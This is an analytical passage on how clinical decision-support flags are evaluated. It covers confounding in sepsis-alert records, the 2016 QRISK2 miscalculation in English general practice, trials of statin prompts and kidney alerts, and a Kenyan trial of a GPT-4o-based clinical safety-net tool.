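The death rate is five percentage points lower with prompt confirmation, even though the flag changed nobody's treatment. Within each row, the death rate is the same with or without prompt confirmation. The overall difference is due to confounding, because the doctor's earlier suspicion affects both the response to the flag and the patient's chance of survival.

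Nemati and colleagues produced the same illusion from real records. They took patients with sepsis from two health systems and replaced the software with simulated coin flips. The flips began when a patient arrived in the emergency department, and the first head raised a flag. For the "confirmed" group, they picked 60% of the patients who had a blood lactate result above 1 mmol/L by the time of the flag. Doctors often order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis. Everyone else went into the comparison group.

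These random flags could not have helped anyone, but at one health system 3.3% of the "confirmed" patients died, compared with 6.4% of the others. At the other system, the figures were 3.6% and 5.1%. The difference remained after adjusting for age, other illnesses and severity, but disappeared after adjusting for whether the patient already had a lactate result.

In their reply, Adams and colleagues argued that real doctors don't respond to flags the way the coin-flip exercise assumed. Every patient in the exercise's "confirmed" group had a lactate result, whereas in the TREWS records, doctors had ordered the test before the flag for 74% of the promptly confirmed patients and 65% of the others. For blood cultures, which look for bacteria in the blood, the figures were 70% and 51%. They repeated their analysis with adjustments for these orders, for intravenous fluids, and for how busy the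 unit was. The death rate was still 2.7 percentage points lower with prompt confirmation (confidence interval 1.1 to 4.5), a modestly smaller difference than before.

The disagreement is about whether test orders measure suspicion well enough. One doctor may order a lactate test as a routine precaution and another because the patient looks terrible, and the adjustment treats them alike. Earlier suspicion therefore probably still accounts for some of the remaining 2.7 points, but the records can't show how much. Both sides had commercial ties, as two of the critics had co-founded a startup and Saria was affiliated with the company Bayesian Health.

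Whoever is right about the deaths, the comparison covers only patients who had sepsis, not those TREWS flagged wrongly, so it can't show how many people received unnecessary antibiotics.

Much of the favourable evidence on patients' survival has similar weaknesses. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, found nine studies that compared AI decision support in live use with ordinary care or an earlier period. Four reported fewer deaths, but only one of these was a randomised trial. A study of TREWS was among the other three.

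Another of the three studies had a better comparison. It used the gradual introduction of a warning system at 19 American hospitals to compare patients who met the rule for a flag at hospitals with the system and at hospitals still waiting for it. The risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower at hospitals with the system (confidence interval 10% to 22%). A patient's group depended on the hospital rather than on anyone's response to the flag, which removes the problems of early suspicion and immortal time. The hospitals could still have differed in other ways. Only randomisation deals with those differences reliably, and researchers have since used it for several sepsis systems.

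### When useful flags look inaccurate

Records can also give a false impression of the software's accuracy. If a flag leads to treatment that prevents a cardiac arrest, the log contains a flag with no arrest after it, just as it would if the flag had been wrong.

We can use the Korean figures to illustrate the size of the effect by assuming that staff action caused the whole difference in arrests. The 32,721 admissions without a flag had 24 arrests. The table compares what the records would contain if staff acted on none of the 2,906 flags and if they acted on all of them.

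| | No flags acted on | All flags acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests among flagged patients | 60 | 31 |
| Arrests among other patients | 24 | 24 |
| Share of flags followed by an arrest | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Share of arrests that followed a flag | 71% | 56% |

The software's predictions are the same in both columns, but in the second it appears to raise twice as many false alarms for each arrest it detects and to miss 44% of arrests instead of 29%. If staff prevented every arrest among flagged patients, the software would appear to detect none.

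Successful treatment can also make a statin score seem to overestimate risk. Suppose a score correctly gives a large group of people a ten-year risk of 10% without treatment. Half of them start a statin, which prevents a quarter of the heart attacks and strokes they would have had, so only 8.75% of the whole group has one. If the score's developers lowered its estimate to 8.75% to match, similar patients would fall below England's 10% threshold and lose their flags, even though their risk without treatment would still be 10%.

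Data recorded after clinicians suspect a condition can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In the commentary on the Epic Sepsis Model, the model's reported success in identifying high-risk patients falls from 87% to 63% when researchers count only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they count only data from before clinicians ordered a blood culture. These percentages are probably areas under the curve, in which case 53% is barely better than chance. The model was largely detecting signs in the record that a doctor was already worried.

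Silent flags avoid part of the problem, but doctors still treat some of the flagged patients for other reasons, so these patients' outcomes don't show what would happen without treatment.

### The QRISK2 fault in English general practice

In 2016, thousands of English general practices learned that their software might have been miscalculating patients' heart risk since 2009. The practices used TPP's SystmOne record system, which included a calculator for QRISK2, the predecessor of QRISK3.

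The equation was sound, but the calculator sometimes applied it to incorrect patient data. General practices record diagnoses as codes from a standard dictionary. QRISK2 used the Read 2 dictionary and SystmOne used CTV3, so TPP needed a table to translate between them. *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (Digital Health, 2016) reports that, according to TPP, the tool had lacked some codes even before the company built it into SystmOne, and translation errors then made the problem worse. If the table left out a code for rheumatoid arthritis, for example, the calculator would treat a patient with that code as not having the disease, and the score would be too low. A code translated to the wrong diagnosis could make a score too high.

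The errors arose when the calculator filled in its form from the patient's record, or when a practice ran a report that scored many patients at once. NHS England explained this in a letter to practices, which Pulse's *In full* reprinted. The score was correct if a doctor cleared the form and typed in the details, because this bypassed the translation table. The public online version of QRISK2 also worked properly, because people typed everything into it.

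In its letter, NHS England dated the discovery to April 2016, but GP leaders told the doctors' magazine Pulse that pop-up messages had warned of possible inaccuracies some months earlier. On 29 April, practices learned how large the problem was and received lists of patients to check. TPP switched off the calculator in May on the orders of the MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices. The regulator said it would look into why the tool had stayed in use so long after the first signs of trouble (Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*). By 9 June, TPP had corrected the code tables and the calculator was working again.

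### How many patients it affected

The published counts seem to conflict. In May, Pulse reported that 2,500 practices were receiving lists of about 20 patients per partner (a GP who co-owns the practice), going back only to October 2015. In June, TPP put the total at 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 at each of 2,600 practices, and NHS England told practices to expect up to about 100. The MHRA (2016), however, referred to "a limited number of patients".

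The June figures are consistent, since 100 patients per practice at 2,600 practices makes 260,000. The May lists are harder to reconcile with these, because a practice with five partners would already have had 100 names from about seven months of scores. TPP probably chose those names by a different rule.

The regulator's wording makes more sense if it referred to people whose treatment should change. TPP said the error had moved only a "handful" of patients across a treatment threshold, and that doctors could check most of the others from their records. But NHS England asked practices to prioritise four groups, made up almost entirely of people whose old and new scores were on opposite sides of a threshold.

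| Priority | Current treatment | Original score | New score | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No statin | Under 20% | 20% or more, or a condition that calls for a statin whatever the score | Under-treatment |
| 2 | No statin | Under 10% | 10% to 20% | Under-treatment |
| 3 | Statin | 10% or more | Under 10% | Over-treatment |
| 4 | High blood pressure, but no drug for it | Under 20% | 20% or more | Under-treatment |

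If the 100 or so patients per practice were the people in these groups, the likely reason the error moved only a handful of them is that TPP calculated the new scores from each patient's latest data. A man who correctly scored 8% in 2010 might score 12% in 2016 because he was six years older, which would put him in the second group even though the fault had never affected him. The total of 260,000 to 270,000 is therefore better read as the number of patients to check than as the number whom the fault left on the wrong treatment.

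Whether a wrong score mattered also depended on the date, because the English statin threshold fell from 20% to 10% in 2014. If the calculator gave a patient 8% instead of 15%, the error would have made no difference in 2012, when both scores were below the threshold, but in 2015 he would have missed the offer of a statin. A patient who scored 17% instead of 24% would have missed an offer in 2012, but by 2015 both scores were above the threshold. The threshold for drugs in mild high blood pressure was 20%, which is why the fourth group has its own rule.

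The four groups can't be used to count the harm, because NHS England designed them to guide future care. A patient who missed out on a statin because of a low score, and who then had a heart attack, would probably have been taking a statin by 2016, so he would not have appeared in either group for people without one. The GP Grant Ingrams, quoted by Pulse, saw "potential harm both ways", since other patients might have suffered side effects from a statin they didn't need. William Beeby, another GP, expected some patients who heard about the fault to stop their statins on their own.

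### Why doctors could not recover the untreated risk

Doctors couldn't tell from a corrected calculator whether patients already on a statin had needed it. A woman might have scored 12% in 2013, started a statin, and scored 8% in 2016. The first score may have been wrong and the drug unnecessary, or it may have been right and her score fell because the statin lowered her cholesterol, which is one of the inputs. To know which, her doctor would need to know what her cholesterol would have been in 2016 without the statin.

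The practice could run the corrected calculator on her measurements from 2013, if it still had them all. That would show whether the original prescription was justified, but not her current untreated risk. NHS England advised doctors to tell such patients that nobody knew their correct untreated score. These patients could carry on with the statin, or try stopping it and have their risk recalculated every year, with the option to restart if it went above 10%.

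### What a doctor could have noticed

NHS England's tests suggested that the average difference between the original and new scores was fairly small. A doctor who saw 9% when the correct figure was 11% had no reason to be suspicious, even though the two figures are on opposite sides of the threshold. Her best chance of catching the mistake was to check the form. If she knew that her patient had rheumatoid arthritis, she might have noticed that its box was empty. But practices use pre-filled forms so that doctors don't have to go through every box, and when a report scored the whole practice at once, she had no form to check.

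Even a doctor who noticed an empty box might not have discovered the fault. She would probably have assumed that a colleague had forgotten to record the diagnosis, and would have ticked the box herself. That would have corrected her patient's score, but TPP would not have learned of the fault, and the next patient's form would have had the same gap.

The seven years are not a measure of automation bias. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many doctors saw a wrong score alongside information that contradicted it, and how many of them relied on the score anyway. Some of the wrong scores came with no visible contradiction, and some doctors may have corrected the form without reporting it.

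Checks across many patients were much more likely to find the fault. The same facts should always produce the same QRISK2 score, so any difference between the built-in and online calculators that isn't due to rounding or software version suggests a fault. TPP could have taken a random sample of records, let SystmOne fill in the form, and had someone type the same patients' details into the online calculator. If the fault affected 1% of patients, a sample of 300 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one affected patient. Testing one invented patient for every relevant code would have been better still, because it would also have exposed errors in rare codes.

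A practice, or TPP, could also have compared totals. If 2% of patients had a recorded diagnosis of some disease but the calculator ticked the box for only 1.5%, it had missed a quarter of the patients with that diagnosis. A log of doctors' corrections would have helped too. A single correction probably reflects a gap in one patient's notes, but if doctors at hundreds of practices keep ticking the same empty box, the software is the more likely cause.

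Checking calibration would have been a poor way to find this fault. Researchers would have had to wait years for enough heart attacks and strokes to occur, many patients would have started statins in the meantime, and scores that were too high would have partly cancelled out scores that were too low.

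## Trials of statin prompts that counted prescriptions

Randomised trials avoid the main weakness of hospital records because researchers choose at random which doctors see a flag. The University of Pennsylvania's health system has run several such trials of statin prompts, and the researchers counted prescriptions in all of them.

The first three trials tested active choice, which means asking someone to decide now between stated options. Without it, a doctor who doesn't think about statins during a visit has in effect decided not to prescribe one.

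### A dashboard in primary care

In the 2017 dashboard trial, Patel and colleagues randomly assigned 96 primary care doctors, with 4,774 patients, to three equal groups. One group got no email. The second got an email with a link to the dashboard and a request to decide about statins for each patient within a week. The third group's email also compared each doctor with their peers, for example by showing that the doctor prescribed statins to 50% of eligible patients while the average doctor prescribed them to 64%. The doctors had already prescribed statins to an average of 63.5% of their eligible patients, and the trial covered only the patients who had not been prescribed them.

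Over two months, doctors who received no email prescribed statins to 2.6% of patients, compared with 6.7% for doctors who received the plain email and 8.0% for those whose email included the comparison. After adjustment, the plain email raised the prescribing rate by 4.1 percentage points, which could be due to chance (confidence interval −0.8 to 13.1). The email with the comparison raised it by 5.8 points (0.9 to 13.5).

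Very few doctors produced these results. Of the 64 who got an email, 28 opened the dashboard and ten signed orders from it. Only two of those ten doctors were in the plain-email group. At the usual rate, about 45 of that group's patients would have got a statin, but 116 did. Those two doctors probably account for most of the 71 extra prescriptions.

Among Black patients, 16.3% got a statin in the plain-email group, compared with 1.2% in the group whose doctors heard nothing. Among all other patients, the figures were 3.0% and 3.1%. Patel and colleagues think this is probably because the doctors who used the dashboard had more Black patients.

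### Pop-ups for cardiologists

In *Effect of Passive Choice and Active Choice Interventions*, Adusumalli, Westover and colleagues (2021) moved the prompt into the patient's record. They randomly assigned 82 cardiologists, with 11,693 patients, to no prompt, a passive prompt that the cardiologists had to open, or a pop-up that made them accept or decline. The main measure was the share of patients prescribed a statin at the dose guidelines recommend, so raising a dose counted as well as starting the drug.

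That share was 40.3% beforehand in the group with no prompt, 39.1% in the passive group and 41.2% in the pop-up group. Compared with no prompt, the passive prompt changed it by 0.2 percentage points (confidence interval −2.9 to 2.8) and the pop-up by 2.4 (−0.6 to 5.0). Neither change was statistically significant, and neither prompt significantly changed the share of patients with a statin at any dose.

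Among the 68% of patients who already had cardiovascular disease, the pop-up added 3.8 points (1.0 to 6.4). Since the overall gain was 2.4 points, the effect on everyone else must have been close to zero. A gain among the patients at highest risk is plausible, but the researchers tested several subgroups and only this one showed a significant effect, so chance may have contributed. Penn Medicine's press release nevertheless opened with this result.

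The press release also describes a survey of the cardiologists, in which only about a quarter of the passive group remembered seeing a prompt, compared with everyone who responded from the pop-up group. Some thought the pop-up was a mistake because the patient already took a statin, but it was recommending a different dose. They may have overridden correct flags because the message included no explanation.

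### Prompts for doctors and texts for patients

*Effect of nudges to clinicians, patients, or both to increase statin prescribing* (Adusumalli, Kanter and Small, 2022) reported a trial with 158 clinicians in 28 primary care practices and 4,131 patients who qualified for a statin but had no prescription. In some practices, clinicians got a monthly comparison with their peers and a prompt that appeared when they entered orders during a visit and gave the reason the patient qualified. In other practices, patients got a text message about statins four days before the visit. A third group of practices got both interventions, and a fourth got neither.

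| Group | Got a statin, year before | Got a statin, during trial | Adjusted effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 5.6% | 7.3% | |
| Patient texts | 4.8% | 8.5% | 0.9 (−0.8 to 2.5) |
| Clinician prompts | 6.0% | 13.0% | 5.5 (3.4 to 7.8) |
| Both | 4.7% | 15.5% | 7.2 (5.1 to 9.1) |

Nudging both clinicians and patients raised statin prescribing by 7.2 percentage points. The separate effects add up to 6.4 points, and the 0.8-point difference is well within the margin of error. *Effect of Nudges to Clinicians, Patients, or Both to Increase Statin Prescribing* (2022), a summary from Penn's health economics institute (LDI), nevertheless calls the combination synergistic. Even with both nudges, about 85% of patients left without a statin prescription.

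The clinician prompts had the least effect on the patients at highest risk. Among patients with established disease, 8.1% got a statin with the prompts and 7.0% with usual care. The figures were 11.0% and 8.2% for patients with a ten-year risk above 20%, and 15.6% and 7.0% for those with a risk of 11 to 15%. These percentages are unadjusted and some of the groups are small, but the pattern is the opposite of that among cardiologists. Patients with heart disease who are still not on a statin probably include many who have refused one or stopped taking it. The cardiologists could also improve their results by raising a dose.

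### What a forced answer changes

A pop-up that requires an answer keeps a doctor from forgetting or postponing the question, which can raise prescribing without making her any better at telling who needs a statin. Suppose the software flags 1,000 patients, of whom 840 should have a statin and 160 should not. Without a prompt, a doctor considers a statin for 10% of each group. Of the patients she considers, she prescribes it to 80% of those who should have it and half of those who shouldn't, which makes 67 right prescriptions and 8 wrong ones. If a prompt makes her consider 20% of each group, she writes 134 right prescriptions and 16 wrong ones. Prescribing rises from 7.5% to 15% of flagged patients, much as it did in the text-message trial, and over-treatment also doubles.

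Requiring a clinician to answer a prompt could improve her judgement if it made her check the record, but she can usually clear it with a quick click. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* describes clinics that switched on a pop-up about sinusitis after running it silently for a period. The share of patients who got the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%, and clinicians took a median of seven seconds to acknowledge the message. Seven seconds is too short to repeat a blood pressure reading or ask about family history, but it isn't necessarily careless, because the clinicians had presumably already assessed the patient.

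Clinicians respond to prompts that interrupt them. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, a randomised trial of flags from a statistical model, clinicians decided to screen patients 18 times as often with a pop-up as with a non-interruptive message. But doctors are sure to see a pop-up and also have to answer it, and neither is true of a passive prompt. The planned opioid trial in *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* should help separate these two effects. Some practices will see only a risk flag, and others will see the same flag with pop-ups that require a choice and a justification. For statins, Veeva's *Statin reminders for improving prescribing in primary care* lists a trial with 3,332 patients that compares interruptive and non-interruptive reminders.

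### Later trials, including machine learning

Four later trials of prompts or decision tools found gains of between 3.7 and 6 percentage points, and in at least three of them the gain could be due to chance.

One trial used machine learning to read clinical notes and write tailored reminders about patients with cardiovascular disease, including their past statins and side effects. VUMC News' *Reminders for clinicians improve prescribing for high cholesterol* (2023) reports that use of high-dose statins rose from 53.6% to 55.2% in the group with reminders and fell from 55.9% to 53.7% with usual care. Medical Xpress (2023) gives the effect as a 3.8% increase, but 2.2 of those 3.8 points come from the fall under usual care. The 3.8-point figure is a fair estimate only if use would have fallen equally in the reminder group without the reminders. To limit alert fatigue, the software sent reminders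 about only half of the eligible patients.

Another trial tested an alert that doctors could dismiss, which recommended stronger treatment for patients at very high risk. Doctors strengthened treatment for 14.1% of patients with the alert and 10.4% without it, according to I.M. Matters' *EHR alert had small effect on lipid therapy in highest-risk patients* (2024). The difference was not statistically significant. The rate was 21.2% when doctors did not dismiss the alert, but this figure has the same problem as the TREWS comparison, because doctors who already meant to change the treatment were probably less likely to dismiss it.

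*Optimizing lipid-lowering therapy for acute coronary syndrome using a decision support system* (Stevens, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool that showed each patient's risk and the likely benefit of different drugs. The trial covered 1,139 patients at 42 European hospitals, most of them recovering from a heart attack. Doctors at hospitals with the tool had to open it before discharging a patient. They strengthened treatment for 71.7% of patients, compared with 65.7% at the other hospitals (risk ratio 1.11, confidence interval 0.92 to 1.33). The researchers had planned for a rate of about 5% without the tool, so there was much less room for improvement than expected.

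In another Pennsylvania trial, a pop-up with a preselected referral to a pharmacist raised statin prescribing by 3.9 points, which was not significant. CHIBE's *How to increase appropriate statin prescribing* contrasts this with a companion trial in which researchers put 975 referral orders in doctors' inboxes, ready to sign in batches. Doctors signed 719 of them, and pharmacists then contacted the patients to discuss treatment. After weighting by practice size, 31.6% of patients got a statin, compared with 15.2% under usual care. Both methods referred patients to a pharmacist, so the inbox orders probably worked better because doctors could handle them together outside visits, while the pop-up interrupted a visit.

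Results for other heart drugs also vary. *Interventions to improve adherence to clinical practice guidelines when treating cardiovascular disease* (McErlean, McCollum and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 46 trials. In one, cardiologists started a heart-failure drug for 29.6% of patients when they saw an alert in the record, 15.6% when they got a monthly message linked to a list of patients, and 11.7% when they got neither. In another, requiring British GPs to give a reason for not starting a blood thinner did not significantly change prescribing.

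### What the researchers counted

After a doctor prescribes a statin, the patient still has to collect it, tolerate it and keep taking it. Patel and colleagues had no data on whether patients collected their tablets. They reported no adverse events, and Penn LDI reports no serious ones in the text-message trial, but periods of two and six months are too short to reveal much about diabetes. The published results also don't include a count of the doctors' reasons for refusing.

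Cholesterol is a better sign than a prescription that patients take their tablets. The dismissible alert made no difference to cholesterol after six months, or to heart attacks and similar events, emergency visits or deaths. AJMC's *Digital QI Intervention Modestly Improves LDL-C Control in Patients With ASCVD* (2026) describes a Brazilian trial of 1,465 patients with cardiovascular disease, in which LDL cholesterol was 6.62 mg/dL lower after six months with a package of decision support, feedback and patient engagement (confidence interval 2.13 to 11.11). The researchers found no significant difference in major cardiovascular events, though six months is a short time to look for one. They tested the whole package together, so the software's contribution is unclear.

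More prescriptions don't always bring better cholesterol control. *Electronic Health Record Alerts to Improve Lipid Lowering* followed patients after a heart attack as their health system switched from a passive alert to one that required clinicians to act or give a reason for not acting. Prescriptions for high-dose statins and other cholesterol drugs rose substantially, but the share of patients who reached their cholesterol goal improved by a similar amount with both alerts.

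Stevens and colleagues did not collect safety outcomes because, they explain, the tool only displayed information about licensed drugs and clinicians were responsible for the decision. This reasoning assumes that clinicians' review prevents harm. In the systematic review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, 10 of 13 randomised trials of prescribing alerts reported no patient outcomes.

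### How over-treatment can go unnoticed

In the example with 1,000 flagged patients, a trial that counted prescriptions would show a rise from 7.5% to 15%. The rise would be the same if all 150 prescriptions, rather than 134, went to patients who needed them.

The 160 wrong flags in that example are close to the number in the pharmacist trial, where 153 of the 975 flagged patients (16%) turned out to have a contraindication, meaning a medical reason not to take a statin. The doctors were not wrong to sign those patients' referrals, because a referral only starts a conversation. But if their signatures had produced prescriptions directly, researchers would have counted each of those prescriptions as a success.

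Trials usually exclude patients with a known reason to avoid statins. Patel and colleagues left out patients with severe kidney disease or a recorded reaction to the drug, and the text-message trial also excluded people near the end of life, according to its registry entry on Syfrah. These exclusions remove the wrong flags that researchers can identify from the record. Only a good reviewer would catch the wrong flags that remain, and the trials don't report how many the doctors caught.

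Over-treatment can also rise among patients who are not in the analysis. The peer comparisons measured how often doctors prescribed statins to eligible patients, so a doctor could improve her figure only by prescribing more, and she might start offering statins more freely to everyone. If a practice has 2,000 ineligible patients for every 1,000 eligible ones, and the share of ineligible patients starting a statin rises from 1% to 2%, 20 more people take the drug needlessly. The Pennsylvania researchers analysed only eligible patients, so they would have missed this increase.

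Researchers could detect it by counting every new statin prescription in the practice and having a sample of prescriptions and refusals checked by a doctor who doesn't know which group had the prompt. Software could reduce the work. Sarraju, Coquet and colleagues (2022), in *Using deep learning-based natural language processing to identify reasons for statin nonuse*, developed language models that search clinical notes for patients' reasons for not taking a statin.

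### Prescriptions as a substitute for heart attacks prevented

Counting prescriptions is still reasonable because placebo-controlled trials have already shown that statins prevent heart attacks and strokes. A trial of a prompt that counted heart attacks instead would need to be far larger and longer.

The number of extra prescriptions can be used to estimate how many events the prompts prevent. In the text-message trial, the clinician prompts led to 5.5 extra statins per 100 patients, and the average ten-year risk among patients without established disease was about 16%. If a statin prevents a quarter of events, the prompts prevent one event over ten years for about every 450 patients flagged. If half of the patients stop taking the tablets early on, that becomes one for about every 900. The risk estimates probably came from the old American score, and PREVENT's would be 40 to 50% lower,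 which would raise the 900 to between 1,500 and 1,800. These estimates assume that every extra prescription was right.

For patients near the treatment threshold, a prescription is a poor guide to benefit. *Clinical Impact of Reporting Coronary Artery Calcium Scores* cites research in which the ten-year number needed to treat was in the thousands for people with no calcium in their heart arteries, 100 for those with a calcium score of 1 to 99, and 12 for those with a score above 100. Two patients with the same estimated risk could be at opposite ends of that range, yet prescribing a statin to either would improve the result equally in a trial that counted prescriptions.

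Counting only prescriptions could make better selection of patients look like failure. *Coronary artery calcium score* describes ROBINSCA, a trial of 43,447 people in which screening with calcium scans led to fewer recommendations for preventive drugs than the usual risk assessment did. By that measure the scans would have looked worse, although nobody has yet shown in a randomised trial that choosing patients by scan prevents more heart attacks.

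Prescription counts are also a weaker measure of success for older patients, because there is less evidence that statins help them. PREVENTABLE, a trial that aims to enrol 20,000 Americans aged 75 and over, is comparing atorvastatin with a placebo and counting deaths, dementia and lasting disability. Results are expected around 2027, according to *Lipid-lowering therapy for primary prevention of cardiovascular disease*. Until then, counting a new statin prescription for a healthy 78-year-old as a success assumes a benefit that PREVENTABLE is still testing.

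## Trials of flags that measured patient outcomes

Statin prompts encourage clinicians to prescribe a drug of proven benefit, but for many hospital flags, nobody has shown that clinicians' usual response helps patients. Trials of these flags have to measure deaths, complications or days in hospital directly.

### Kidney alerts at six hospitals

Acute kidney injury is a sudden fall in the kidneys' ability to filter the blood. About 15% of hospital patients have it, and it is associated with a nearly tenfold increase in deaths in hospital. It has no symptoms of its own, and doctors record it in fewer than half of cases. Many health systems, including the UK's National Health Service, introduced automatic alerts, assuming that patients would do better if doctors noticed it.

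Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested this assumption with 6,030 patients at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven Health System. When software detected a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, it randomly assigned the patient to a visible pop-up or a silent flag. The pop-up appeared whenever a clinician who could write orders for the patient opened the chart. If the clinician clicked to agree or disagree that the patient had kidney injury, the pop-up stopped appearing to that clinician for 48 hours. The pop-up let the clinician add the diagnosis to the problem list and linked to a menu of tests and scans, but it didn't recommend treatment or identify drugs that might be damaging the kidneys.

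Wilson and colleagues randomised patients rather than clinicians because many clinicians share the care of each hospital patient, and seven opened a typical patient's chart. With this design, doctors who saw the pop-up for some patients might have become more alert to kidney injury in the others, but the researchers found no sign that the difference between the groups changed as the trial went on.

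The main outcome was worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days. It occurred in 653 of 3,059 patients with a visible alert (21.3%) and 622 of 2,971 with a silent one (20.9%), for a relative risk of 1.02 (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). The researchers had hoped for a 20% reduction, and the interval makes a reduction of more than about 7% unlikely.

False alarms can't explain this result. Only 11 of the 6,030 patients were wrongly identified as having kidney injury, because of laboratory errors. Clinicians noticed the alerts but changed their care only slightly.

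| Care | Silent alert | Visible alert |
|---|---|---|
| Intravenous fluid infusion ordered within 24 hours | 34.8% | 38.4% |
| Urine test within 24 hours | 14.9% | 17.0% |
| Creatinine measured again | 85.2% | 87.2% |
| Kidney specialist consulted within 14 days | 23.9% | 23.8% |
| Kidney injury on the problem list | 63.0% | 70.0% |

The largest change was in documentation. Acute kidney injury has many causes and no proven general treatment, so a clinician who learns of it may have little to add to the patient's existing care.

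### More deaths at two of the hospitals

The overall death rate was 8.9% in both groups, but it differed greatly between types of hospital. Four of the six were teaching hospitals.

| | Deaths with visible alert | Deaths with silent alert | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |

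At the two non-teaching hospitals, 27 more patients died with visible alerts than would have died at the silent group's death rate. At the teaching hospitals, 28 fewer died by the same calculation. The alerts may have harmed patients at some hospitals and helped about as many at others, or the difference between the two results may be due to chance.

In May 2018, before alerts began at either non-teaching hospital, Wilson and colleagues added a test for differences between hospitals to their protocol. That test gave a borderline result (P = 0.05). They divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after they had seen the results, so the P value of 0.003 for deaths at the non-teaching hospitals overstates the evidence. There are 15 ways to pick two hospitals out of six. If the alerts had no effect on deaths at any hospital, the probability that at least one of the 15 pairs would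 give a P value of 0.003 or lower could be as high as 4.5%, so chance is still an unlikely explanation.

Other evidence makes the harm somewhat more believable. Two years before the trial, 8.6% of patients with kidney injury at the non-teaching hospitals died, the same as in the silent group, so that group's death rate was not unusually low. Adjusting for how ill patients were at the start lowered the relative risk from 1.82 to 1.58, but the whole confidence interval (1.08 to 2.31) was still above 1. In an earlier trial by the same team at another hospital, 7.7% of patients died with alerts and 7.1% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

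Wilson and colleagues suspected that the difference in deaths arose because doctors had given too much fluid, which can flood the lungs. If so, the difference should have shrunk when the analysis accounted for who received fluid, but it did not. Breathing rates and oxygen levels, which would reveal fluid overload, didn't explain the deaths either. Drugs, specialist consultations, the type of clinician who saw the alert, and the number of other alerts also failed to explain them. But there were only 92 deaths at the two hospitals, so this kind of analysis could easily miss a cause that accounted for some of them.

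Several possible explanations remain untested. The alert may have distracted clinicians from a more urgent problem, or made them feel obliged to act, perhaps for fear of a lawsuit. Larger hospitals may have safeguards, such as checks on drug doses, that catch the resulting mistakes. Wilson and colleagues think it is too early to blame the hospitals' non-teaching status, since the two hospitals may share some other feature.

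The ethics boards had allowed the trial to run without patients' consent because an alert seemed to pose minimal risk. Wilson and colleagues write that this assumption "proved incorrect". That wording is firmer than their description of the hospital results as a source of hypotheses. An independent safety board checked the data four times during the trial but never separated them by hospital, so it could not have seen the pattern.

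### An AI safety net in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult, a tool at the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health, uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check nearly every decision in a visit, whereas the kidney alert applied a simple rule to one condition. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. As the officer fills in the record, the model reads it and returns a green, yellow or red rating with advice. A red rating is a flag that the officer has to acknowledge, but she can keep her plan.

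Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, reported a cluster-randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a harmful prescription. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing their group, and doctors then judged each reported event.

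Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The unadjusted odds ratio is 1.08, which slightly favours working without the tool. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool.

The two figures can point in opposite directions because the groups' patients came from the clinics in different proportions. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with AI Consult saw 1,088 of the trial's patients and officers without it saw 401. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585.

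| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 failures in 3,000 (3%) | 40 failures in 1,000 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 failures in 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 failures in 3,000 (1%) |
| Total | 98 failures in 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 failures in 4,000 (1.75%) |

The tool lowers the failure rate at both clinics, but the total makes it look harmful because most of its users' patients were at the clinic where failure was more common anyway. Adjustment corrects for this by comparing officers within the same clinic. The Kenyan analysis also accounted for differences between officers, since a few officers with unusually many failures can noticeably shift a total of about 100.

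The adjusted figure is therefore the fairer comparison, but it is compatible with no effect. The estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so these 14 results are not independent.

In absolute terms, the model's estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range of 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Fourteen patients with AI Consult and 17 without it died or were admitted to hospital, too few to compare. Detecting a modest difference in such serious events would take more than 100,000 patients.

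AI Consult didn't clearly improve the diagnosis or treatment of high blood pressure either, which was the care most similar to statin prescribing. Officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults with the tool and 5.5% without it. They began treatment for 23 of the 132 newly diagnosed patients with the tool and 36 of the 153 without it. Both differences could be due to chance.

### Which advice the officers followed

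A panel of Kenyan family doctors also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the AI's advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 91.8% of cases. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of the officers' decisions unjustified.

That last figure could mean that officers followed bad advice or that they ignored good advice. The paper's flow diagram separates the two.

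| Panel's rating of the advice | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate, or mostly so (918) | 180 | 532 | 206 |
| Neutral (40) | 6 | 25 | 9 |
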